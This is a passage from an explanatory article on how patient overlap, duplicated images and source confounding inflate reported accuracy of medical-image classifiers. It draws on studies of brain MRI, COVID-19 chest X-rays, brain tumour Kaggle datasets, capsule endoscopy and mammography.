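| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 46.9–48.2% | 94.0–96.1% | 47.1 |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 43.0–53.9% | 92.6–97.8% | 46.1 |
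| OASIS, random labels | 200 | 49.3–53.4% | 93.7–95.9% | 43.7 |

The ranges cover the three networks, and the last column gives the average of their gaps. Under both splits, accuracy is the share of slices, not patients, that a network classifies correctly.

Later papers quote two different results from this study. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) cites a fall from 94% to 66%, which is the result for one network, the partly retrained VGG16, on the 200 people from OASIS. Others cite the abstract's range of 29 to 55 points of inflation. The abstract lists 29 points for ADNI, 30 for OASIS, 48 for PPMI and 55 for Versilia, each roughly the largest gap among the three networks. The 55 is the least representative, because it comes from one network on 34 people, and that network scored 43% when the data were split by person, which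 is worse than guessing. The average gap on Versilia is 46 points. The study's results table also has two wrong gaps for ResNet-18. It prints 30.19 points on ADNI and 44.06 on PPMI, but the accuracies give 28.19 and 48.06. The means above use the corrected values.

When scans from the same people appear in both the training and test sets, scores lie between 93% and 99%, whether the disease is Alzheimer's or Parkinson's and whether there are 34 people or 200. The gap between these scores and those from a clean split therefore depends mostly on how badly the networks do on new people. On the Parkinson's scans, they did no better than chance on new people, but a team that split by slice would have reported nearly perfect results.

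A network normally does worse with fewer training examples. When Yagis and colleagues cut the OASIS data from 200 people to 34, accuracy on new people fell by about 12 points, but accuracy with shuffled slices stayed the same or rose. A smaller dataset contains fewer people for the network to memorize, so the studies with the least data can report some of the best results.

### A control with random labels

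As a control, Yagis and colleagues also gave each of the 200 people from OASIS a random label, "patient" or "healthy", and trained the networks again. Accuracy was about 50%, the level expected by chance, when they split the data by person, but 94% to 96% when they split it by slice.

All slices from the same person had the same false label, so a network could reach 94% only by matching test slices to training slices of the same person. Scores with the real labels were 94% to 99%. A high slice-level score on these scans is therefore almost no evidence that a network can detect Alzheimer's disease.

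The study followed up a result from Hon and Khan, who had reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people and whose code split the data by slice. Yagis and colleagues' fully retrained VGG16 closely reproduced that score, along with the leakage, when slices were shuffled (97.0%). Its accuracy was 66.1% when no person appeared in both the training and test sets.

However, the clean scores in this study are probably too low. The networks memorised their training data, and ResNet-18 classified every training slice correctly but only 69% of the OASIS slices from new people. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that better training might have improved the clean scores and narrowed the gap. They show that slice-level scores are inflated, but not how well a good network can recognise Alzheimer's disease.

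### What remains after a clean split

Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) give a better estimate in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*. Before training anything, they set aside 100 Alzheimer's patients and 100 healthy people from ADNI as a test set, which they left untouched until the end of peer review. They also tested on all suitable people from OASIS and from AIBL, an Australian study of ageing. To measure leakage, they trained one slice-based network twice, first splitting the data by person and then by slice. The table shows balanced accuracy.

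| Evaluated on | Trained with split by person | Trained with split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Validation images | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| ADNI, untouched test patients | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| AIBL | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| OASIS | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The two networks perform about equally well on new people, but splitting by slice inflated the validation score to 25 points above the network's score on the untouched ADNI patients. A team that used the slice-level split and had no other test set would have reported a perfect result.

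Networks that process three-dimensional images did better. The best one looked only at the region around the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease damages early, and had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on the ADNI test patients. A linear support vector machine, a much older and simpler method, reached 0.88. On OASIS, the balanced accuracy of the cleanly trained networks fell to between 0.61 and 0.73, a drop that patient overlap cannot explain. Wen and colleagues point out that OASIS uses different diagnostic criteria and counts people with mild impairment as Alzheimer's patients.

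Telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people is also of limited use to doctors, who can usually do this already. Predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years is more useful. The networks scored only 0.69 to 0.74 on this task when tested on ADNI patients.

Wen and colleagues also reviewed 32 papers that had used such networks on brain MRI. They found clear leakage in six and could not rule it out in ten more. Those 16 papers are exactly half, although the abstract says "more than half". By their classification, five of the 16 clearly had images of the same person on both sides of the split, and three more may have had them. Most of the other eight had no independent test set or did not describe one clearly. All six papers that reported more than 0.91 for separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people were among the 16 with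 clear or possible leakage.

One of the six, by Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, reported an accuracy of 0.99 and released its code. Two other teams ran that code as a baseline, and both got 0.82. Wen and colleagues list the paper as a possible case of patient overlap, which would explain the difference. But both teams were promoting their own methods and may have put little effort into tuning the older one, so their lower accuracy does not prove leakage.

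Overlap has a smaller effect with whole scans than with slices. Bäckström and colleagues deliberately put scans from different visits of the same person on both sides of the split, and Wen and colleagues report that this raised accuracy by 8 points. Scans made months apart still show the same brain, but they differ more than neighbouring slices do.

### Why reviews disagree about how common leakage is

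Young and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that only two met all three of their criteria, a result often cited on its own. A study had to keep each person's data in one part of the split, test on an independent dataset, and account for other differences between the groups, such as age, sex and scanner. Most failed the last two requirements, with only seven having an external test and only eight fully controlling for other differences. On leakage alone, they rated 27 of the 44 as low risk.

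Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable result in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, rating 85 of 91 studies from 2025 as low risk.

| Review | Studies covered | No leakage found, or low risk | Possible or unclear | Clear or high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 32, up to January 2019 | 16 (50%) | 10 | 6 |
| Young and colleagues | 44, mostly 2020–2023 | 27 (61%) | 11 | 6 |
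| Sulaimanov and colleagues | 91, from 2025 | 85 (93%) | 5 | 1 |

Practice may well have improved. Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, although the first figure represents only two of three studies.

The search terms account for some of the difference. Sulaimanov and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned bias, external validation, generalizability, reproducibility or data leakage, a restriction that Wen and colleagues did not use. Researchers who write about these problems are more likely to have avoided them, and the search could easily have missed papers by those who shuffled their slices without considering leakage.

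The 2025 studies also used different data. Most dealt with tumours, strokes and other conditions that matter to neurosurgeons. Only nine of the 91 relied on public datasets, whereas 30 of the 44 studies in Young and colleagues' review used ADNI. Hospitals know which scans belong to which patient. About three quarters of the 2025 studies also had an external test, and a test set from another hospital will rarely include people from the training set.

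All three reviews depend heavily on what papers report about themselves. Sulaimanov and colleagues note that they did not verify what the researchers had actually done, so a paper that reports a patient-level split gets a good rating even if its code splits the data differently. The ratings also depend on who reads the paper. Wen and colleagues listed Hon and Khan's study as a possible case of leakage, while Yagis and colleagues, who had examined the code, called it a clear one. Wen and colleagues considered the leakage clear in a study by Farooq and colleagues, but Yagis and colleagues only suspected it.

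These reviews therefore don't establish how common leakage is today. To measure that, someone would have to draw a random sample of recent papers, without filtering for words like "bias", and check the code that made the splits.

Young and colleagues also found that accuracy averaged 78.5% in the low-risk studies, 91.3% in the moderate-risk studies and 97.1% in the high-risk studies. This fits the experiments but is weaker evidence, because the studies differ in patients, tasks and types of data, and some used brain waves or speech instead of MRI. The best-tested result they cite is an accuracy of 82%, much lower than the usual headline figures. It comes from Klingenberg and colleagues, one of the two teams that met all three criteria, who tested their network on four datasets.

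### Tissue slides, blood cells and pairs of eyes

The same mistake can happen whenever a dataset contains several images from one person. Pathologists' digital tissue slides are too large for most networks, so researchers cut them into small tiles. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* cites work by Bussola and colleagues in which scores rose by up to 41% when tiles from the same person were in both the training and validation sets.

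The measured effects are much smaller for blood cells. A widely used malaria dataset has 27,558 images of single cells from only about 200 microscope slides. In *MalariaNet*, Hou, He and colleagues (2026) compared a random split of the cells with one that keeps all cells from the same slide together. Accuracy fell from 97.1% with the random split to 95.6% with the split by slide. That drop is only slightly larger than the variation between seeds, but all eight networks they tried scored lower with the split by slide. The eight results are not independent, since the networks used the same data, but their agreement is still better evidence than one small difference.

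The effect is probably small because each label describes a single cell rather than the patient. An infected person's blood also contains many healthy cells, so recognising the slide is not enough to tell whether a particular cell contains a parasite.

Even this small leak misled the researchers about which design was better. With the random split, several components of their network each seemed to improve accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points. When each slide was kept on one side of the split, these gains shrank to the level of chance and some became losses. A different final layer seemed to add 7.0 points on images from another site, but after training without the leak it added 1.8, with a variation of 5.5 points between seeds.

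Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, studied 10,661 white blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia. A random split, which can put one person's cells in both the training and test sets, raised the AUC from 0.880 to 0.920 for one classifier and from 0.878 to 0.916 for another. Both classifiers used image features from a network that Albzour did not retrain. Albzour suspects that a fully trained network would gain more from the overlap, because it could also learn how each person's cells look, but did not test this.

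Earlier papers on the same dataset fit this pattern only loosely. Patient overlap makes very high scores easier to get, but it doesn't guarantee them. Two papers that used the official test set reported F1 scores of 0.88 and about 0.90. Of two that used a random split, one reported an F1 score of 0.979 and the other an accuracy of only 86.2%.

*Eye-Specific Supervision* tested whether training a network on photographs of one retina helps it with the same patient's other eye. For 362 of the 500 test patients, the study moved the left-eye images into the training set, keeping the set's total size the same. It then compared a network trained on this set with one trained on neither eye. Because both were tested on the same right-eye images, differences in test images, which spoiled many comparisons on ChestX-ray14, could not affect the result.

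Over three seeds, the network trained on the left eyes had an average AUC of 0.925, against 0.913 for the other network. The gain appeared with all three seeds, but the team tested only one for statistical significance, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.17). The first network had no advantage on the 138 patients whose eyes neither network had been trained on.

A person's two eyes resemble each other less than two neighbouring slices do, and they often need different labels. Averaged over the disease categories, about 44% of affected patients had the disease in only one eye. Many teams had copied each patient's diagnoses to both eyes, which labelled healthy eyes as diseased. When the researchers used the correct label for each eye, the AUC rose by 0.027, more than twice the effect of the overlap.

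### Datasets without patient identifiers

A patient-level split is easy to make if the dataset records which images come from the same patient. Every file name in the malaria dataset includes the slide number, so Hou and colleagues could regroup the cells years after the images were released. Other datasets lack this information, especially those assembled from several older ones.

*BrainFusionNet*, a paper about a network that classifies brain tumours, illustrates the problem. Its MRI slices come from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle and lack complete patient identifiers. The researchers kept the training and test sets that came with the data and added five-fold cross-validation on the training images. Accuracy averaged 98.9% across the folds, with a standard deviation of 0.17 points. They present this stability as evidence that the network is robust, but the scores would be just as stable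 if every fold contained slices of the same patients, because the overlap would inflate all five by about the same amount.

Researchers can sometimes recover some of the missing patient information. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* traced 917 test images in a Kaggle brain tumour dataset to an older collection, and all but two showed a patient who was also in the training set. Grouping the images by patient lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.8 points, although copied files had also inflated the scores. Images that nobody can trace cannot be reliably split by patient, so measuring how the network performs on new people requires a test set from another source.

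## COVID-19 chest images and brain tumour MRI: datasets merged from other datasets

Many public medical-image datasets combine older ones. Someone downloads several datasets, sorts the images into new folders and uploads them under a new name. The merged dataset is larger and easier to use than the originals, but it may contain duplicate images, and it rarely records which images show the same person. Its images of sick and healthy people may also come from different hospitals. Hundreds of research groups ran into these problems in 2020, when they tried to detect COVID-19 on chest images.

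### What a review of the COVID-19 papers found

In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for every paper and preprint from January to early October 2020 that presented a machine-learning model for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. Of the 2,212 records they found, 2,150 remained after removing duplicates, 415 after screening titles and abstracts, 319 after reading the full texts, and 61 after checking how well each paper described its method. The 2021 journal version includes 62. Both versions conclude that none of the models was of potential clinical use.

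Roberts and colleagues excluded four fifths of the papers at the final check. For deep-learning models, they picked eight items from CLAIM, a reporting checklist for medical-imaging AI, that they considered essential for rebuilding a model. They excluded 215 of the 254 deep-learning papers because they missed any of these items. In 132 papers it was unclear how the team had chosen its final network, in 125 how it had pre-processed the images, and in 105 how it had trained the network.

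An excluded model was not necessarily bad. Roberts and colleagues judged only the text of each paper, even where released code contained the missing details. About a quarter of the excluded deep-learning papers failed on a single item. Roberts and colleagues write that many more papers would have passed if they had stated how the images were resized, cropped and normalised.

They then rated the 61 remaining papers for bias in four areas: the patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Fifty-four papers had a high risk of bias in at least one area, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. Only 13 papers reported an external test, and in one of these the test dataset contained both datasets on which the team had trained its network, so the test was not external. The ratings are based on reading the papers, not rerunning the models, so the verdict means that no paper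 gave enough evidence to justify clinical use. Some of the models may have been better than the published evidence could show.

Roberts and colleagues call merged collections "Frankenstein datasets". One team combined several COVID-19 datasets without realising that one of them already contained another. Anyone who trains a model on one of those two datasets and tests it on the other will believe they are independent, although some of the test images are also training images.

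Sixteen of the 61 papers took their comparison cases from a set of pneumonia X-rays published by Kermany and colleagues, in which all the patients were between one and five years old. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network can score well on such a mixture by telling children from adults.

### Source confounding and the COVID-19 networks

The children's X-rays are a case of source confounding, because the dataset an image came from gave away its label. Its possible effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of diseased images that come from source A and q the share of healthy images that come from A. Suppose a model recognises only the source and gives every image from A the higher score. If it compares one diseased and one healthy image, it is right when only the diseased one comes from A, and it ties when both come from the same source. Its AUC is then

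AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2.

If equal shares of the diseased and healthy images come from A, the AUC is 0.5. If 70% of the diseased and 30% of the healthy images come from A, it is 0.70. If all the diseased images and none of the healthy ones come from A, it is 1, even though the model uses no information about disease. Calling every image from A diseased gives a balanced accuracy equal to the AUC in each case.

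Many COVID-19 datasets were close to this last case. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the X-rays. A network could still identify which dataset an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1.00, and could identify COVID-19 images with an AUC of 0.68.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested how training on a merged dataset affects a network's performance at a new hospital. They built one dataset the same way as six earlier COVID-19 studies. Its 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and images from websites, and its negative ones came from ChestX-ray14, which was collected at a single American hospital. Both groups in the second dataset came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from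 several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from one hospital. They kept each patient's images together when splitting the data and trained DenseNet-121, the same kind of network as CheXNet.

The networks did very well on held-out images from their own dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested the networks trained on the first dataset on the Spanish images, predictive performance fell by half, presumably meaning that the AUC's margin above 0.5 halved. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, so taking both groups from one region had not solved the problem.

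A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for several reasons, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, lost as much performance. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the images from scientific papers might have shown unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and included patients whose lungs looked normal.

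They then found that the output depended on the lungs, but also on the edges of the picture, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart and the small "L" or "R" that marks the patient's side. These letters look different in the two source collections. When the team swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such an effect. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks used these cues, but not how often the cues determined the output.

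Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals, so an external test can miss them. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and both tasks also worked on the other dataset. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, or if very sick patients are X-rayed from the front in both, a network can use sex or beam direction to predict COVID-19 in the external test too. Because half of the performance was already gone and shortcuts may explain part of the rest, the team concludes that only a minority came from signs of the disease. It is plausible that shortcuts explain part of the remaining half, but the team did not measure this.

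In their preprint, DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that they had built themselves, based on those in earlier papers. In an announcement, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) described the journal version as examining several models that others had proposed, and reported the same reliance on shortcuts.

Better data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each designed to detect one particular shortcut. It found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets may still contain shortcuts for which the study had no detector.

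### Three kinds of contamination in brain tumour MRI

Much of the research on classifying brain tumours also uses datasets made by merging and copying other datasets. In the audit mentioned earlier, Vangala and colleagues had planned to test how well networks transfer from one public collection to another, but they changed their plan when they discovered that one collection contained most of the other.

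They mainly study a collection that Nickparvar published on Kaggle. It combines three older datasets, Figshare, SARTAJ and Br35H, and has four classes: glioma, meningioma, pituitary tumour and no tumour. SARTAJ also circulates on its own, and some papers use it as a second dataset. But 82.9% of its 3,264 images are also in Nickparvar's collection, mostly as identical files. A team that trains on Nickparvar's collection and uses SARTAJ as an external test set is therefore testing mostly on its training images.

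Vangala and colleagues give the size of the main collection as 7,023 images, but the official split they describe has 5,600 training and 1,600 test images, or 7,200 in total. The figures probably come from different releases. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, audited the current release and counted 5,616 training and 1,600 test images, or 7,216 in total, while a 2025 study used 7,023. Two papers that name the same dataset may therefore have used different test images, and contamination rates measured on one release may not hold for another.

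Copies of images on Kaggle often differ slightly from the originals because someone has resized or recompressed them. To find these copies, Vangala and colleagues shrank every image to 64 × 64 grey pixels and calculated the correlation between the pixel values of each test image and each training image. The correlation is 1 for identical images and doesn't change if one is brighter or has more contrast. They counted a test image as leaked if its correlation with any training image was at least 0.98, and found 460 such images among the 1,600 in the test set (28.8%). Raising the threshold to 0.995 still left 432, so the result hardly depends on the exact cut-off.

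The team had first tried a common shortcut for finding copies, a 64-bit difference hash, which reduces an image to a coarse grid and records only whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour. Two images count as copies if at most five of the 64 bits differ. The method works for ordinary photographs, but all brain scans show a similar bright oval on a dark background, so scans of different people can have nearly the same hash. The team tested it on Kermany's X-rays of children, where they had found no identical files and no pairs with a correlation of 0.98, and it flagged 93% of the test images as copies.

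The check is slightly circular, because the correlation method helped show that the X-rays were free of copies. The distribution of the correlations is better evidence. The typical test image had a correlation of 0.919 with its best match in the training set for the brain scans and 0.900 for the X-rays, so both datasets contain many similar pictures. Only the brain scans had a separate cluster of correlations close to 1.

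Asare used a different hash to find candidate pairs, then compared their pixels and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.95. About a third of the 8,922 candidate pairs failed this check. By this looser standard, 569 of the 1,600 test images (35.6%) had a near-copy in the training folder. Ten of the accepted pairs had contradictory labels. If the two images in each of these pairs really show the same slice, at least one of them has the wrong diagnosis.

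Training and test sets can share patients even when they share no images, and a search for copies will not reliably detect this because two slices from one scan are different pictures. The Kaggle versions omit patient identifiers, but the original Figshare release includes them. It has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 per person. Vangala and colleagues used the same correlation method to match the Kaggle images to these originals and recover the identifiers. They could trace 201 of the 1,600 test images, and for 192 of those (95.5%) the training set contained another slice from the same patient. None of the "no tumour" images matched, which is a reassuring check on the matching, since the Figshare release contains only images with tumours.

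The 95.5% applies only to the one-eighth of the test set that the team could trace. Using looser matching, Asare traced 305 test images and found a shared patient for 296 of them (97.0%). Nobody knows the rate for the other images, because SARTAJ and Br35H came without identifiers.

To measure source confounding, Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier using only each image's width, height, file size, colour format and compression settings. On the official test set, it separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. It reached 0.652 on the four classes, where guessing would give 0.25.

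This is possible because the tumour and "no tumour" images come largely from different sources. In Asare's count, 391 of the 400 "no tumour" test images match Br35H, but only 96 of the 1,200 tumour images do. By the formula above, someone who knew only whether an image came from Br35H could tell the two groups apart with a balanced accuracy of ½ + (0.978 − 0.080)/2 = 0.949.

The table shows balanced accuracies from Vangala and colleagues' audit. The first three columns cover all four classes, and the networks' scores in those columns are averages over three seeds.

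| Classifier | Official test set | Near-copies removed | SARTAJ images absent from the main collection | Tumour or no tumour, official test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed network | 0.589 | 0.622 | 0.491 | 0.830 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.862 | 0.882 | 0.924 | 0.965 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.894 | 0.830 | 0.967 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.912 | 0.982 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.893 | 0.984 |
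| VGG-16 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.986 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.903 | 0.985 |
| Swin-T | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.935 | 0.989 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.989 |
| File information only | 0.652 | – | – | 0.959 |

In the last column, the classifier without pictures scores within 0.01 of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two networks that many published studies use. The networks cannot have used the same information as that classifier, since they receive only pixels, resized to a common format. But the pixels also carry traces of their source, such as sharpness, brightness and framing. A score of 0.97 on this task could come from recognising tumours, recognising images from Br35H, or both.

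### Why removing the copies did not lower the scores

The scores rose by 0.009 on average after the copies were removed. Most of the rise came from the three weakest networks, and none of the other six changed by more than 0.003.

According to the mixture formula from the first section, duplicates raise a score by λ·(a(leaked) − a(clean)). Here λ is 0.288, so an unchanged score means that the network did equally well on leaked and clean images. For ResNet-50, the formula implies an accuracy of about 0.82 on the leaked images, against 0.894 on the clean ones, even though the leaked images were nearly the same as images it was trained on. The formula is only approximate for balanced accuracy.

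The leaked images may be harder, but Vangala and colleagues also suggest that twelve rounds of training on randomly altered images may have been too few for the networks to memorise individual images. They tried to settle the question with two models never trained on these collections. BiomedCLIP, a model for biomedical images, scored 0.035 higher on the leaked images, while the general-purpose model CLIP scored 0.101 lower on them, so the team drew no conclusion.

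Whatever the reason, the stable score does not clear the benchmark. The "clean" images are free only of near-copies, and their own accuracy is again a mixture:

a(clean) = μ·a(known patients) + (1 − μ)·a(new patients),

where μ is the share of these images that show someone from the training set. If μ is about 0.955, as among the traceable images, then a clean accuracy of 0.950 is compatible with any accuracy on new patients, even zero. In practice it will be far above zero, but this test set cannot show how far. Source confounding can inflate even the accuracy on new patients, if their images come from the same sources.

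Asare removed near-copies and also, as far as the identifiers allowed, images from shared patients, and here the scores did fall. Six networks had classified 94.5% to 95.6% of all test images correctly, but only 90.3% to 91.7% of the 773 that remained. It follows that they had classified 98.4% to 99.5% of the 827 removed images correctly.

Part of this gap comes from a change in the mix of image sources, not from memorisation. The networks correctly classified more than 98% of the Figshare images but only 80% to 85% of those from SARTAJ, whose glioma labels Nickparvar had warned were unreliable. Almost none of the remaining images come from Figshare. Leaving out the Figshare images alone would lower accuracy by about 1 point, out of a total drop of 3.5 to 4.2 points. The rest could reflect leakage or other differences between the sources, and the published numbers do not separate the two.

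Asare also found some evidence that the networks use the brain itself and not only the edges of the picture, which DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks partly relied on. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points when he blacked out everything around the brain, but dropped to between 26% and 40% when he blacked out the brain and left the background (chance is 25%). However, images from different sources also differ in sharpness and contrast inside the brain. From the networks' internal representation of a tumour image, Asare could tell whether it came from Figshare or SARTAJ in 82% to 86% of cases, compared with 71% for always naming the more common source.

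### Tests on other collections

The obvious remedy is to test on images from another source, but these are surprisingly hard to find for brain tumours. Vangala and colleagues removed every SARTAJ image that overlapped with the main collection, which left only 559. The nine networks scored 0.030 lower on these than on the official test set. Vangala and colleagues write that three networks did better on the SARTAJ images, but their results show this only for ResNet-18.

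They call this an external test, but SARTAJ is one of the three sources of the training data. The networks had already been trained on some of its images, and the rest may well show some of the same patients. One would therefore expect a small drop even if the networks had learned to recognise the images' sources.

The third collection in the audit has 253 images, nearly half of which are also in the main one. Six networks trained on this smaller collection had an average balanced accuracy of 0.745 on held-out images from it, 0.673 on Nickparvar's test set and 0.565 on the cleaned SARTAJ images. The held-out test had only 76 images, too few to conclude much about any single network.

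Asare thought BDNeuro-MRI, a set of 5,941 images described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, was a separate source. A search for copies showed that 4,266 of the images (71.8%) were near-copies of images in the Kaggle collection. On the other 1,675, the six networks scored between 77.6% and 95.0%, although they had been within about one point of each other on the official test set. MedSigLIP, a model pretrained on medical images, scored lowest, although it had done best on the validation images.

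If Asare had not looked for copied images, he would have underestimated the 17-point gap between MedSigLIP and the best network. Assuming both classified 99% of the copied images correctly, MedSigLIP would have scored 0.718 × 99% + 0.282 × 77.6%, or about 93%, on all of BDNeuro-MRI, and the best network would have scored 98%, a gap of only 5 points.

Even the cleaned result needs some caution. Asare trained each network only once, so MedSigLIP's poor performance may be partly due to chance. If most of the images attributed to a hospital come from public collections, the origin of the rest is also uncertain.

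### How copies lose their documentation

In almost all of these cases, the missing information had been recorded but was not passed on with the images. The Figshare dataset included patient identifiers, but the Kaggle versions omitted them. Kermany and colleagues had published their X-rays as images of children. On Kaggle, many researchers came to know the set as the "Mooney dataset", and Roberts and colleagues found that papers using it often did not mention the patients' age. Most images in public COVID-19 collections had also been converted from DICOM, the format hospitals use, to ordinary picture files. The conversion removed the record of the scanner and its settings, which researchers would need to check for source confounding.

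*ReuScope* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez and others, 2024) as having documented repeated content and lost origins in datasets derived from other datasets. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, says that people keep discovering errors and shortcuts in a dataset after its release, but that these findings rarely appear where others download it. The same can happen to documentation by a dataset's own makers. CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, was released without a datasheet, a structured description of how the data were collected. Some of its makers later helped to write one, but the original dataset does not link to it.

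A proposed public database links each dataset to later findings about it. The first version covers 16 datasets and 24 findings. It depends on volunteers to add more, and nobody yet checks the quality of their additions.

Researchers sometimes overlook documented overlap between datasets. Nickparvar's dataset page lists SARTAJ as one of its sources, so the two collections are not independent.

### Capsule endoscopy

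A capsule endoscope is a swallowable camera that films the gut as it passes through. Capsule Vision 2024, a competition to recognise ten types of finding in such films, released 37,607 training and 16,132 validation images from four sources. The organisers split the images at random and reported excluding duplicates. Choi and colleagues nevertheless found 221 validation images that were byte-for-byte identical to a training image. In 177 of the 216 groups of identical files, the training and validation copies had different labels.

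The largest source, Kvasir-Capsule, had no identical files across the training and validation sets, so a search for duplicates would have found no problem. But all 41 of its videos contributed images to both sets, and the training image closest to a validation image was typically the next frame.

Choi and colleagues then ran an experiment that shows how easily such an audit can be misread. They trained a network ten times with all the training images and ten times without those from Kvasir-Capsule. Balanced accuracy on the validation images fell from 82.5% to 61.2% when those images were removed. On validation images from the other three sources alone, however, the networks trained without Kvasir-Capsule did better by 1.4 points. The 21-point drop doesn't measure leakage alone, because removing the source took away useful examples along with leaked frames, including nearly everything the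 network could have learned about how ulcers look in that source. The share of ulcers it found fell from 97.6% to 9.6%.

They also produced source confounding more or less on purpose, with a training set of 10,596 images in which the dominant source differed between findings. A network trained on it had a balanced accuracy of 0.734 on the full validation set but only 0.388 on the three smaller sources. A random training set of the same size gave 0.779 and 0.695. The team then replaced 66 ulcer images from Kvasir-Capsule with 66 from an Indian hospital, AIIMS, which supplied all the ulcers in the three smaller sources. Balanced accuracy on those sources rose by 0.098. Because the metric is an average over ten classes, this is about the rise that would result if the network went from missing almost every ulcer there to finding almost every one.

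The audit is incomplete because no patient identifiers connect different videos, so nobody can count how many people appear on both sides of the split. The organisers decided the competition on a separate test set of 4,385 images from AIIMS, not on the validation images. Choi and colleagues' network, trained on all the images, had a balanced accuracy of 28% on the test set, down from 82.5%. The two sets come from different hospitals and have different mixes of findings, so leakage can account for only an unknown part of the drop.

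### Mammography

In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) tested whether a classifier could predict the labels of breast X-rays without seeing the images. They examined six public datasets and decided to investigate further any in which non-medical information predicted the label with an AUC of 0.60 or more. Some of their results are below.

| Dataset | Information the classifier received | AUC |
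|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, public archive | Image dimensions | 0.979 |
| KAU-BCMD, all images resized to 224 × 224 | Simple measures of texture | 0.847 |
| CMMD | Which of its sub-collections the patient belongs to | 0.775 |
| CMMD, first sub-collection only | Image dimensions | 0.500 |
| CMMD, first sub-collection only | Simple measures of texture | 0.581 |
| CMMD, first sub-collection only | Serial number of the patient | 0.993 |
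| CBIS-DDSM | Image dimensions | 0.654 |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | Image dimensions | 0.573 |
| INbreast | Image dimensions | 0.486 |

In KAU-BCMD, no image size occurred among both the normal and the suspicious breasts. Resizing the images removes this difference, but the second row suggests that traces of the original size remain in the texture, perhaps because shrinking a large image changes its sharpness more than shrinking a small one. But texture can also reflect the breast itself, so the 0.847 is less clear-cut than the result for the dimensions.

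The serial numbers in CMMD are not part of the images, so they can do harm to an image-based network only if something visible, such as the scanner or its settings, changed as the numbers went up. The last CMMD result does show that passing a few tests doesn't guarantee a dataset is free of problems, since this sub-collection passed both tests the team had planned but failed one they added afterwards.

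Several other choices came after the first results. Toufah and colleagues, who all work for the company Qanary, had written down the threshold before they examined CMMD, but only in an internal document. They tested their own copy of KAU-BCMD without any plan, and it was only after seeing the numbers that they decided to judge datasets by the average over 20 random splits. That decision determined the outcome for CBIS-DDSM, because both of its official splits stay below 0.60. KAU-BCMD's result is too extreme to depend on such choices, but it rests on only 60 suspicious breasts against 938 normal ones. The team also obtained the public archive from Kaggle rather than from the dataset's makers, so the confounding may have arisen when someone made the copy.

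## CheXpert and LIDC-IDRI: scores computed on a chosen subset of labels

A published score can change even when the images and the network stay the same, because it is usually an average over several findings and the researchers choose which findings to include. A network with an AUC of 0.90 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and 0.70 for pneumonia has a mean of 0.80. If the researchers report only effusion, the score is 0.90, which is also correct but measures performance on a different task.

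### The five findings that CheXpert scores

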